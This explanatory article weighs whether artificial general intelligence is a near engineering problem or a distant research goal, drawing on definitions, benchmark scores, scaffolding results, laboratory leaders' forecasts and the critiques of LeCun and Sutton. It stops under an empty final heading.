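# Whether artificial general intelligence is a near engineering problem or a distant research goal

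## What the two views claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. AI researchers, company leaders and forecasters disagree about how far away AGI is and what kind of work remains. Those who hold the engineering view expect known methods, extended by ordinary research and more resources, to produce AGI within years. Those who hold the research view think it needs discoveries that nobody has made yet and nobody can schedule. Many people stand somewhere in between, and a few think the question is already settled.

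OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The company did not officially call the model AGI, according to Android Authority (2026). Later that month, Musser put the question to several researchers in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Ben Goertzel, one of the first people to adopt the term AGI, had been using Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. Joscha Bach, another early figure, thought a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than people do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argued that AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, because they could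 do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

Much of this spread comes from differing definitions of AGI. Agüera y Arcas separates generality, meaning how many kinds of task a system can attempt, from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow set of tasks, while the early language models could attempt many kinds of task but were barely articulate. Someone who defines AGI by generality alone can date it to the early 2020s, and someone who also requires expert skill at everything can say it hasn't arrived yet.

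### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This economic standard doesn't specify which work counts, how much of it makes up "most", or how the system does the work. OpenAI's April 2026 principles put less weight on AGI than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

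Surveys of researchers use a stricter standard. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues and asked many of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ...". Respondents were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to exclude jobs such as jury service, where being human is the point. The definition therefore includes physical tasks and requires machines to cost less than human workers.

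Small changes in this wording can shift the forecast by decades, so a survey date means little without the exact question. Grace and colleagues asked a different group of respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two answers should be similar, but the dates at which respondents collectively gave even odds were about seventy years apart. The surveyors do not know why. Perhaps people pictured physical work when they read "occupation" and desk work when they read "task", or perhaps they estimated when machines would be adopted rather than when the work would be feasible for them, despite the instruction.

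Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from psychology instead of economics. On their account a system counts as AGI once it equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities ("versatility") and their depth ("proficiency"). To make that measurable they borrow the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built up over a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together. From it they take ten abilities:

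- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning, meaning the solution of unfamiliar problems
- working memory, which holds information during a task
- long-term memory storage, which keeps what the system has newly learned
- long-term memory retrieval, including the avoidance of invented facts
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice, and they warn against trusting the total alone, because a system could reach 90% and still forget everything between sessions.

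The three definitions would classify the same machine differently. A system that does all desk work superbly but cannot wire a house could score 100% on the ten abilities, which leave out motor skills, but it would fall short of high-level machine intelligence. Whether it met the charter's definition would depend on how much of the economy's value lies in desk work. A system with no lasting memory that outperforms people at most paid jobs, because its builders have surrounded it with enough databases and checks, would meet the charter's definition but fail the ten-ability test. The charter also explicitly requires autonomy. The ten abilities leave it out, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, so a system that only answers questions might pass the ten-ability test.

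*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by whether a system must be able to *do* tasks as delivered or to *learn* them. It favours learning, partly because speed of adaptation can be measured, while a list of everything a system should do never ends. It also argues for dropping the term AGI, on the ground that human intelligence is itself specialised. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has replied that brains are extremely general, since given enough time, memory and data they could learn anything computable. Whoever is right about that, AGI will seem close to people who define it by doing and look at today's results, but it may seem distant to those who define it by learning and look at how models acquire their skills.

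Forecasters also differ over which event they are predicting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND synthesis largely drafted by language models and checked by RAND researchers, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is used in widespread products, and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Clearer definitions do not end the dispute. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

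### How developers make current models

What counts as a "known method" depends on how current systems are built. In pretraining, the first stage, developers have a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers or "weights", predict each next word in an enormous quantity of text, and they adjust the weights after every error. Predicting well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model attempts problems, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the developers adjust the weights to favor whatever scored well. The first reasoning models, in 2024, added extra computation at the time of answering, which the model uses to work through intermediate steps before replying. An agent is such a model running in a loop with software that lets it open files, run code, look at the result and choose its next step.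 The weights normally stay fixed after training, so a model retains nothing from its work unless the surrounding software stores it.

Scaling means improving models by using more computing power, data and training. Fried reported that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips, and that other models played a significant part in supervising it. Research also contributed. In a statement that 9to5Google quoted, OpenAI credited "years of research and big bets" in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (the effort to make a model act as people intend). Progress at the laboratories has for some time come from both bigger runs and new ideas, which is one reason why a simple contrast between "engineering" and "research" misleads.

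### Three sizes of advance

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, offer a finer scale. Khoja is one of the co-authors of the ten-ability definition, and the article asks what it would take to close the gaps that the definition exposes. It sorts advances by size:

- **Business-as-usual work** is incremental research and engineering of the kind AI laboratories already do, such as training on better audio data or cutting the time a model takes to respond.
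- **A standard breakthrough** is an advance about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. It opens up a new way of improving models and leaves most of the existing machinery in place.
- **A paradigm shift** reshapes the field, as pretrained transformers did. The transformer is the network design, dating from 2017, on which the large language models rest.

On this scale, the engineering view still allows for some invention. Khoja and Hiscott themselves think AGI needs one standard breakthrough, in continual learning (lasting learning from experience after a model's release), along with business-as-usual work on everything else. Someone who holds the research view would expect at least one paradigm shift, or several breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. A weakness of the scale is that people can measure an advance only after it has happened. Reasoning models look like a standard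 breakthrough in hindsight because they fitted so easily onto existing models, but someone guessing in 2022 how big a step reliable mathematical reasoning would take could easily have called it a paradigm shift.

"Engineering" also commonly means building systems around a model instead of training a larger one. Developers give the model what they call scaffolding, such as tools, a search engine, notes that persist between sessions, or a second model to check its output. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd describes a popular position that the raw intelligence already exists and only the right scaffolding is missing. Writing before Astra appeared, he rejected this position because some of the gaps looked to him like gaps in raw skill. He added that even if only scaffolding were missing, building it might be a large part of the job.

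Hendrycks and colleagues are warier still. They describe "capability contortions", in which developers use a strong ability to cover for a weak one. A model that can take in a whole codebase at once seems to remember the project, but the method is expensive, and they expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Developers can also use a search tool to make up for a model's unreliable recall. Whether a contortion counts as a solution again depends on the definition. An employer who applies OpenAI's charter cares only that the work gets done, while the psychologist needs the model to have the ability itself.

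A person who calls AGI an engineering problem may mean that it can be reached through larger training runs, incremental research or better scaffolding, and evidence for one of these does little to support the others. If an unchanged model does twice as well with better tools around it, that supports the case for scaffolding but provides almost no evidence about whether a larger model would have done the same.

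### The kind of work and the time it takes

Whether AGI needs only engineering or also a new discovery does not settle how soon it will arrive. In 1937, the atomic bomb was eight years away, though it still depended on a discovery that nobody could have scheduled. Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of power from the atom as "moonshine" four years earlier. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, about six and a half years later.

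Controlled fusion had the opposite history. By the end of the 1930s physicists understood that fusion powers the stars, and in 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how hot and dense a fuel must be, and for how long, before a reactor can yield more energy than it consumes. The remaining problem was largely one of engineering, though hot plasma also behaved in some ways that scientists had not expected. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it, but no fusion plant yet supplies a grid.

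Money explains part of the contrast. The wartime bomb project employed more than 100,000 people at its height, and fusion research never received effort on that scale. Two cases picked with hindsight also cannot show how often a missing discovery comes quickly or a known route turns out to be slow. But they do show that the kind of work and the length of the wait can vary separately, so there are four possible positions on AGI.

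| | Near: years | Far: decades |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly engineering** | Known methods, pushed further, are enough. Parallel: the atomic bomb after 1939. | Builders know the route, but the steps are slow, costly or unreliable. Parallel: controlled fusion. |
| **Mostly science** | A discovery is missing, and somebody makes it soon. Parallel: the atomic bomb as things stood in 1937. | A discovery is missing and does not come for a long time. Parallel: the alchemists' hope of turning one metal into another, which had to wait for nuclear physics. |

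The engineering view is that artificial general intelligence is near and that the remaining work is engineering. The research view is that it still depends on unsolved research problems, and people who hold this view usually expect it to be distant. They can hold this view without predicting decades, because it claims only that nobody can plan on an early date, and luck could still bring one.

Public statements about AGI often indicate when it might arrive or what kind of work it requires, but not both. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, as Khoja and Hiscott report. That timeline is equally consistent with slow engineering and a moderately difficult discovery. Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, has argued that an intuitive grasp of how the physical world behaves may need more fundamental advances, but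 this doesn't imply a date. Hassabis has named memory as a key missing capability and has also said AGI could arrive in five years. These remarks place him among those who think AGI is near, but they don't show whether he thinks it requires a fundamental discovery, because he may expect ordinary research to solve memory.

How urgently to act is a separate question. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with the contingencies that defence planners prepare for. Planners work out a response to a possible attack by asking whether it is plausible, how much damage it would do and how badly prepared they are, even if they disagree about how likely it is. People who accept the same forecast can also want different responses, since a government official and a venture capitalist weigh security against innovation differently. Someone who thinks AGI is probably decades off may still want safeguards now, because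 a one-in-ten chance of it arriving in five years is enough to worry about. Another person may expect it in three years but see little reason to hurry, trusting institutions to adapt.

### How evidence separates two views

Supporters of each view can usually point to something that fits it. Fit alone proves little, because the same observation may fit the rival view nearly as well. What counts is the likelihood ratio: how probable the observation is on one view, divided by how probable it is on the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, then gives

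new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose somebody starts with even odds between the engineering view and the research view and, for simplicity, treats them as the only candidates. A new model then does very well on a hard test. The probability of that result was 0.8 if the engineering view is right and 0.5 if the research view is right. The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, so the odds move from 1:1 to 1.6:1 in favor of the engineering view. Even though the engineering view predicted the result, its probability rises by only about 12 percentage points, from 50% to 1.6 ÷ 2.6, or about 62%.

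If the model had failed the test, the ratio would have been 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, and the probability of the engineering view would have dropped to about 29%. So when one side makes a confident prediction, a failure lowers the probability of its view more than a success raises it. Observations that both sides thought unlikely can be the strongest evidence. If an event had a probability of 0.3 under one view and 0.03 under the other, the ratio would be 10, and observing the event would raise the first view from even odds to 91%.

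Weak evidence can add up. Five independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, would raise a probability from 50% to about 91%. But results in AI are seldom independent. Developers run dozens of tests on the same model, and a single improvement in training may raise its scores on most of them, so many record scores can amount to little more than one observation.

The probabilities are judgements, and people can easily adjust them after seeing a result. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by 9to5Google. Holders of the engineering view can say they expected this. A holder of the research view can answer that developers are good at beating any fixed test that a machine can score, and that the result was always about as likely as not. If that person would have said so beforehand, the ratio between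 the two views' probabilities is small. If they would have put the chance at 0.1, against 0.8 on the engineering view, the score should move someone who started at even odds to about 89% confidence in the engineering view.

An observation may help decide between the rows of the table of four positions but be of little help in deciding between the columns. Proof that some ability needs a new kind of network would be strong evidence for "mostly science", but much weaker evidence about the date, since the new network might come soon.

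## The case for a near engineering problem

People who think AGI is close and mostly a matter of engineering usually begin with the history of the field, in which general methods that use more computation have kept beating methods that researchers built by hand. Several of these general methods still produce gains. Proponents add that models lack only a few abilities, and that companies have put enormous sums and many of their best people to work on them. Someone could accept the history and still doubt that so few abilities are missing.

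### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, concluded in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that over seventy years of AI research, general methods able to use more computation had far outperformed methods built on researchers' own knowledge. Chess programmers had tried to capture how strong players understand a position, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves. About twenty years later, the winning Go programs learned largely by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods that learned from recordings outperformed systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

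Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Over the few years of a typical project, the drop in price hardly matters, so a researcher who adds human knowledge gets a better result straight away. Over decades the price falls enormously, and the hand-built parts then get in the way because, unlike search and learning, they don't improve when the machine gets faster.

If the lesson holds, people can build intelligence without first understanding it. Judging by past results, when a model can't do something, a general learner with more computation will probably learn to do it without anyone having a theory of that ability.

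But the lesson gives no dates. Chess programmers worked for more than four decades before Deep Blue, which also contained a good deal of knowledge that grandmasters had helped put in. Researchers also had to invent the general methods, including the transformer. And Sutton now criticizes large language models, the models people most often use his essay to defend. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they rely on human-written text, which is itself a store of human knowledge, and that systems that learn from their own experience may overtake them. Supporters of the engineering view can answer that reinforcement learning already gives models this kind of experience, at least in mathematics and programming, where a program can score each attempt.

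### Sources of improvement that still work

Bob McGrew, who used to lead research at OpenAI, argues in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that AGI requires transformers, scaled pretraining and reasoning, and that all three are in place. He expected pretraining to bring diminishing returns in 2025 while reasoning drove progress. The argument depends on another method taking over when one yields less, as happened in 2024, when many observers thought progress was stalling and the first reasoning models appeared.

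Training models to reason also produces new training data. Developers give a model a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, keep the chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer, and train the next model on them. That model solves harder problems, and its solutions become training data too, so developers don't have to wait for people to write more text. But the method depends on tasks that a program can check. No program can quickly tell a good business strategy from a bad one, and it is uncertain how far skill at checkable problems carries over to problems of that kind.

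Scaffolding is another source of progress. Nvidia, the chipmaker, put a scaffold called AVO around Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5. It had a memory that survives when the model's context fills up, and a supervisor that pushes the agent towards another strategy when it starts repeating itself. The score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles went from about 30% to 100% with no change to the model's weights, according to 新智元's Chinese commentary *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* ("Altman's Last Battle! AGI Delivered in Four Months", 2026). Two other teams had reached 100% in the preceding weeks with quite different scaffolds around the same model. François Chollet, who created the test, objected that Nvidia had used only the public demonstration games, and compared the result to clearing a video game's tutorial levels. The organisers keep other games hidden for proper scoring. The size of the jump is therefore doubtful,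 but scaffolding is hard to dismiss altogether when three teams reached 100% separately.

Asked in the spring of 2026 how far models trained mainly on text could go, Greg Brockman said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the question was settled: "it is going to go to AGI. We see line of sight." He also said that dividing OpenAI's computing power among projects had become painful, because almost any mathematically sound idea now gives fairly good results. If he is right, the laboratories are limited more by computing power than by a lack of ideas.

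### The ability audit

Khoja and Hiscott give the most careful treatment of the idea that the remaining gaps can be listed. They started from GPT-4's and GPT-5's scores on the ten abilities and set aside knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, where models already matched or beat most educated people. For each of the other seven, they assessed in October 2025 how large an advance would close the gap.

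| Ability | Where models fell short | Grounds for expecting progress | Size of advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of a spatial-reasoning test, against 88.9% for people. The best models barely beat chance at judging whether a video was physically possible. | GPT-4o had scored 43.8% on the spatial test fifteen months earlier. | Business as usual |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Models did worse than most people on picture puzzles. | Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when the same puzzles came as text. | Business as usual |
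| Auditory processing | The large companies' voice models were weak. | A start-up, Sesame AI, had built much better ones. | Business as usual |
| Speed | GPT-5 was slower than people at some visual, audio and computer tasks. | Cost and speed improve every year. | Business as usual |
| Working memory | GPT-5 scored 59.7% on a test of remembering a space while moving through it, below the human average. | GPT-4o had scored 38.8%. Working memory for text was already at human level. | Business as usual |
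| Long-term memory retrieval | GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of questions on a test of obscure facts. | Anthropic's models did so far less often. | Business as usual |
| Long-term memory storage | Both models scored zero. | Laboratories had begun to work on it in earnest. | Standard breakthrough |

The evidence varies considerably in strength. For hearing and invented facts, other systems had already done much better than GPT-5, which nearly proves that known methods can narrow the gap. For spatial reasoning and visual working memory, the only evidence is that scores rose from one model to another. The verdict on reasoning depends on the claim that models reason well enough but perceive images poorly. One engineer supported this claim by enlarging ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic. The models' performance dropped sharply, though a person would hardly notice the change.

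The case is weakest for intuitive physics. Khoja and Hiscott show no upward trend for it and argue only that general progress tends to improve many abilities at once. That may well be true, but the same argument applies to any gap.

They admit that continual learning is the least certain item. To support their claim that it is one standard breakthrough away, they quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who suggested in August 2025 that developers might train a model to specialise in learning from its context, or even update its weights as it works. Amodei said there were "lots of ideas that are very close to the ideas we have now". These are things to try, and researchers can list the missing capabilities without knowing how long they will take to develop.

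Holders of the engineering view can reasonably reply that reasoning was once on the list of missing capabilities too. Early attempts to teach models long chains of reasoning by reinforcement learning failed because one unreliable step spoiled everything after it, and developers had nothing to reinforce when a model never reached a right answer. Once the underlying models made fewer errors, much the same idea worked. Continual learning may become workable at a similar threshold. But a single success, chosen in hindsight, can't show how often such gaps close this way.

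Another worry about equal weights is that the total can hide a disabling gap, as Hendrycks and colleagues warned. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero, because each scored zero for storage. Khoja and Hiscott concede that a whole system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link", and by that standard GPT-5 was no nearer to AGI than GPT-4. So although "halfway" fairly describes the average, it may be a poor description of the distance left.

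The objection has less force against their forecast. Khoja gives a 50% chance that some company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Each of the ten abilities counts for a tenth of the total, so even a model with 100% on nine of them would need more than 50% on the tenth to score above 95%. A model that forgot everything it learned could not reach that score.

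A simple extrapolation gives a similar date. The score rose from 27% to 57% in the twenty-nine months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or roughly a point a month. At that pace, a model would pass 95% around the autumn of 2028. But two scores are weak evidence of a trend, and much of the rise came from adding image and audio support, which developers can only do once, while none came from storage.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks more breakthroughs are missing than Khoja and Hiscott do. According to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he told Forbes that the company had basically built AGI, then took it back a few days later, calling the statement "spiritual". He said reaching AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though probably not a big one. On Khoja and Hiscott's scale, that sounds like several standard breakthroughs and no paradigm shift.

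The chance of reaching AGI soon depends on how many breakthroughs it still needs. Suppose each has an 80% chance of arriving within five years. If AGI needs only one, the chance of reaching it by then is 80%. If it needs four and they are independent, the chance is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. They probably wouldn't be independent, since the same laboratories and computers would be behind all of them, so the true figure for four would fall between 41% and 80%.

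### Money, staff and automated researchers

When OpenAI set out its research goals in October 2025, it also announced plans for $1.4 trillion of computing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Money on this scale pays for many attempts to close each gap. It can't guarantee that any of them succeeds, and investors have been wrong before, but thousands of well-equipped people are more likely to solve a problem soon than a few academics are.

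The companies also hope to hand over much of the work to AI. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explains why that might be enough. He writes that the field advances mostly through routine work, which he calls "meat and potatoes". Researchers enlarge some part of a working system, see what breaks, find an engineering fix and enlarge it again. New ideas such as the transformer come only occasionally. Clark puts the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved.

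Part of the evidence for that number comes from a test in which Anthropic asks each of its models to make the training code for a small language model run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of 2.9 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of four times. In another test, AI agents further trained small, freely available models to do well on set benchmarks. The best agents scored between 25% and 28%, about half of the 51% that human researchers had reached with the same models. Clark concedes that AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas", and considers it mildly bad news that nothing has clearly outdone the unexpected move DeepMind's AlphaGo played in 2016. He thinks AI could still improve itself without such ideas, but more slowly.

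OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave dates for this plan in October 2025. He said the company would have a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher, able to run its own projects, by March 2028, The Decoder reported. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as preferring such a target to trying to "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". His preference is sensible because outsiders can hold a company to a described task and a date more easily than to a promise of "AGI".

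OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had met its first goal, an "intern" system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI counted running time, and an agent can run for a day and produce little, so the figure does not show three days of research output, which is how Kahn (2026) described it in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

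OpenAI probably met the goal by its own definition, but the company wrote that definition and did the measuring, and an AI classifier judged whether the agents' tasks had succeeded. Success rates rose between January and July, but a human still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is compatible with being an intern, since someone is supposed to direct an intern, but it is a long way from the 2028 goal. High-level planning also still made up only a minimal share of what the agents produced.

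Meeting the first goal is therefore weaker evidence for the engineering view than the headline suggests. Many people who hold the research view could have expected a machine to handle well-defined tasks by 2026, since their doubts are about whether machines can choose the questions and judge the answers. The March 2028 goal requires much of that, so reaching it on time would be far stronger evidence. Pachocki doesn't seem worried about whether OpenAI will reach it. Kahn quotes him as writing that the core challenge is "not 'getting there'" but doing so in a way that keeps people involved.

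### What laboratory leaders have said

In a November 2024 interview with Garry Tan of the start-up investor Y Combinator, Altman said that OpenAI basically knew what to do but that a huge amount of work and some unknowns remained. He is often credited with saying that year that AGI had become only an engineering problem, which appears to be a paraphrase of this interview. In his best-known statement, a January 2025 blog post, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". About two weeks later, amid rumours that OpenAI had already built AGI, he told followers to cut their expectations "100x" (Fortune, 2025).

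His later remark about medium-sized breakthroughs shows that someone can know how to build something and still have many things left to invent. In September 2025 he made a weaker claim, saying he would be very surprised if models by 2030 couldn't do things that people cannot.

Anthropic's leaders have given earlier dates. Khoja and Hiscott report that Amodei forecast "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026, and that Clark predicted in September 2025 that AI would be smarter than a Nobel laureate across many disciplines by the end of 2026 or 2027. In January 2025 Amodei had more loosely predicted powerful capabilities within two or three years. These forecasts are for expert-level performance in many fields, which in some respects is a higher standard than matching a capable human.

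OpenAI's leaders have also estimated how close the company is to AGI. In May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Brockman said it was 80% of the way there, according to techyes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*. He explained that the models were smart and capable but "not fully connected to the world". Heath (2026) interviewed the company's leaders in August for *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*. That month, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, still put OpenAI 20% short of AGI, while Altman expected it to have a system he would be willing to call AGI by the end of the year, according to 新智元.

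Brockman's figure stayed the same between May and August, although OpenAI was preparing Astra in those months. It seems to be more a general impression than a measurement. His explanation suggests that he saw the missing fifth largely as a matter of connecting models to tools and workplaces, which would earn no points on the ten-ability test.

All of these speakers have a commercial interest in saying AGI is near. Futurism pointed out at the time that Altman's January 2025 claim suited OpenAI's need for ever more money and computing power. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave it another incentive, because some of Microsoft's rights were then due to end once OpenAI reached AGI. Altman's post did not directly address the two companies' profit-sharing arrangement, according to *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says ‘we know how to build AGI’*. By August 2026 the incentive was a share sale, which forecasters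 expected in 2027. 新智元 argues that AGI by the end of the year would be the most important page of the prospectus, turning a company that burns money on models into one that has already reached its goal.

A motive to say that AGI is near makes the statement weaker evidence. The usual reply is fair: the motive doesn't make the statement false, and these people see unreleased models months before anyone else does. But suppose a chief executive would announce that AGI is near with probability 0.9 if the engineering view is right and 0.7 if it is wrong, because the company needs investors either way. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3, so the announcement should raise someone's probability for the engineering view from 50% to only about 56%.

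Much of the case also survives the objection about motives. The Center for AI Safety, where Khoja and colleagues tested GPT-5's spatial reasoning, is a non-profit with no model to sell, and anyone can rerun a public benchmark. Remarks that go against a speaker's interest also deserve more weight than sales talk. It was in Altman's interest to tell Forbes that only engineering remained, but he said that OpenAI still needed a lot of breakthroughs.

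## The case for a long-range research goal

Most people who see AGI as a long-range research goal accept that today's models are useful. Yann LeCun grants that they do well at code and mathematics, and Richard Sutton said in July 2026 that they already have real economic value. But these critics doubt that better versions of the same kind of system will lead to AGI, and they disagree about what is missing. LeCun thinks it is a model of the physical world, and Sutton thinks it is the ability to learn from experience. François Chollet has long pointed to how efficiently a system learns new skills. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks generalise unreliably and need other kinds of components.

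### A model of the physical world

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta to start AMI Labs, which builds "world models". Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun considers large language models a dead end. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun said that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere without human help. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he concluded that language had turned out to be easy for machines and the real world hard. Code and mathematics consist of fairly predictable sequences, which suits a system that predicts the next word, but most of what happens in the world is much harder to predict.

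A world model predicts the results of an action. A machine with one can compare several courses of action before choosing one, which is what LeCun means by planning. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, add that the machine shouldn't try to predict every pixel. A video of a street includes the flutter of every leaf, which nobody can predict, and a network trained to predict it wastes most of its computation. The designs they favor learn a compact description of a scene and predict how that description will change.

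They also argue that language models become unreliable over long tasks. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose every token has an independent chance *e* of being wrong, and one wrong token ruins the answer. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1%, that gives about 37% for 100 tokens and roughly one in 23,000 for 1,000 tokens.

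The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are doubtful, because models can correct their own errors. Reasoning models do so routinely, and agents get an error message when their code fails. If a system repairs 99 of every 100 errors, the effective error rate drops from 1% to 0.01%, and the chance of a correct 1,000-token answer rises to about 90%. So the formula doesn't set a limit on language models, whose accuracy depends heavily on the share of errors they can repair, which researchers can measure.

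The argument about the physical world is stronger. Supporters of the engineering view can reply that the teenager has already spent sixteen years watching things move, so "a few hours" badly understates the training. But that doesn't explain why companies still haven't built the self-driving car after collecting far more hours of driving than any teenager will ever see. A better reply is that the large companies are working on world models too. 商傳媒's *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026) mentions Google DeepMind's Genie project and OpenAI's research on video models that learn physical dynamics. LeCun could be right that world models are the missing piece, and the companies he criticises could still build them first.

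His conclusion hasn't changed since 2025. He concedes the successes in code and mathematics, but his theory already allowed for them.

### Learning from experience

Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. A human brain uses roughly the same amount of power.

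Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals by adapting one's behaviour. He argues that language models learn to imitate human behaviour, so they have no goals of their own, and that without a reward they can't tell whether their actions were good. He also argues that they can't establish for themselves whether a statement is true. In a speech on 17 July, reported in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (金, 2026), he added that developers have used up much of the best human data. He wants machines to produce their own data by acting and observing the results, so that the supply grows with their ability.

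Sutton cited AlphaGo and AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for olympiad mathematics, as proof that this works. But AlphaProof fits his argument poorly, because DeepMind started from a pretrained language model and then had it learn by attempting proofs. Laboratories now train their reasoning models in a similar way, so his complaint about missing rewards applies only to pretraining.

His objection to what happens after release is harder to answer. A model that has been used in an office for a year has the same weights as on its first day. Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis" is that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that what an agent has learned is only ever an approximation, which the agent must keep updating. Supporters of the engineering view would say that notes and a search engine can do much of the updating. That may be enough for a tax adviser who needs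 this year's rates, but it seems less likely to work for skills that people find hard to write down, such as judging which clients are hiding something.

Sutton has proposed a design called OaK, for "options and knowledge", in which an agent sets its own subproblems and learns a skill for solving each one. It also learns where each skill leads, so it can plan in large steps. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports that he said on 19 July that nobody can build OaK yet and that AGI might take five, ten or even twenty years. In the same talk, he criticised people who treat a world model as a low-level physics simulator, and said a proper one should be able to answer a question such as whether taking a certain job would make you happy. LeCun and Sutton both reject the current approach, but they are looking for rather different things.

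On some points Sutton is closer to the engineering view than his reputation suggests. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also calls catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, "totally curable". The cure would draw on continual backprop, an algorithm he helped develop that keeps resetting a few of the network's least useful units so that it stays able to learn. If he is right, one of the main obstacles to continual learning may need only a standard breakthrough. The low end of his forecast is also no later than many forecasts from people who hold the engineering view. He remains skeptical of language models, though, and calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

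### Skill and the efficiency of learning

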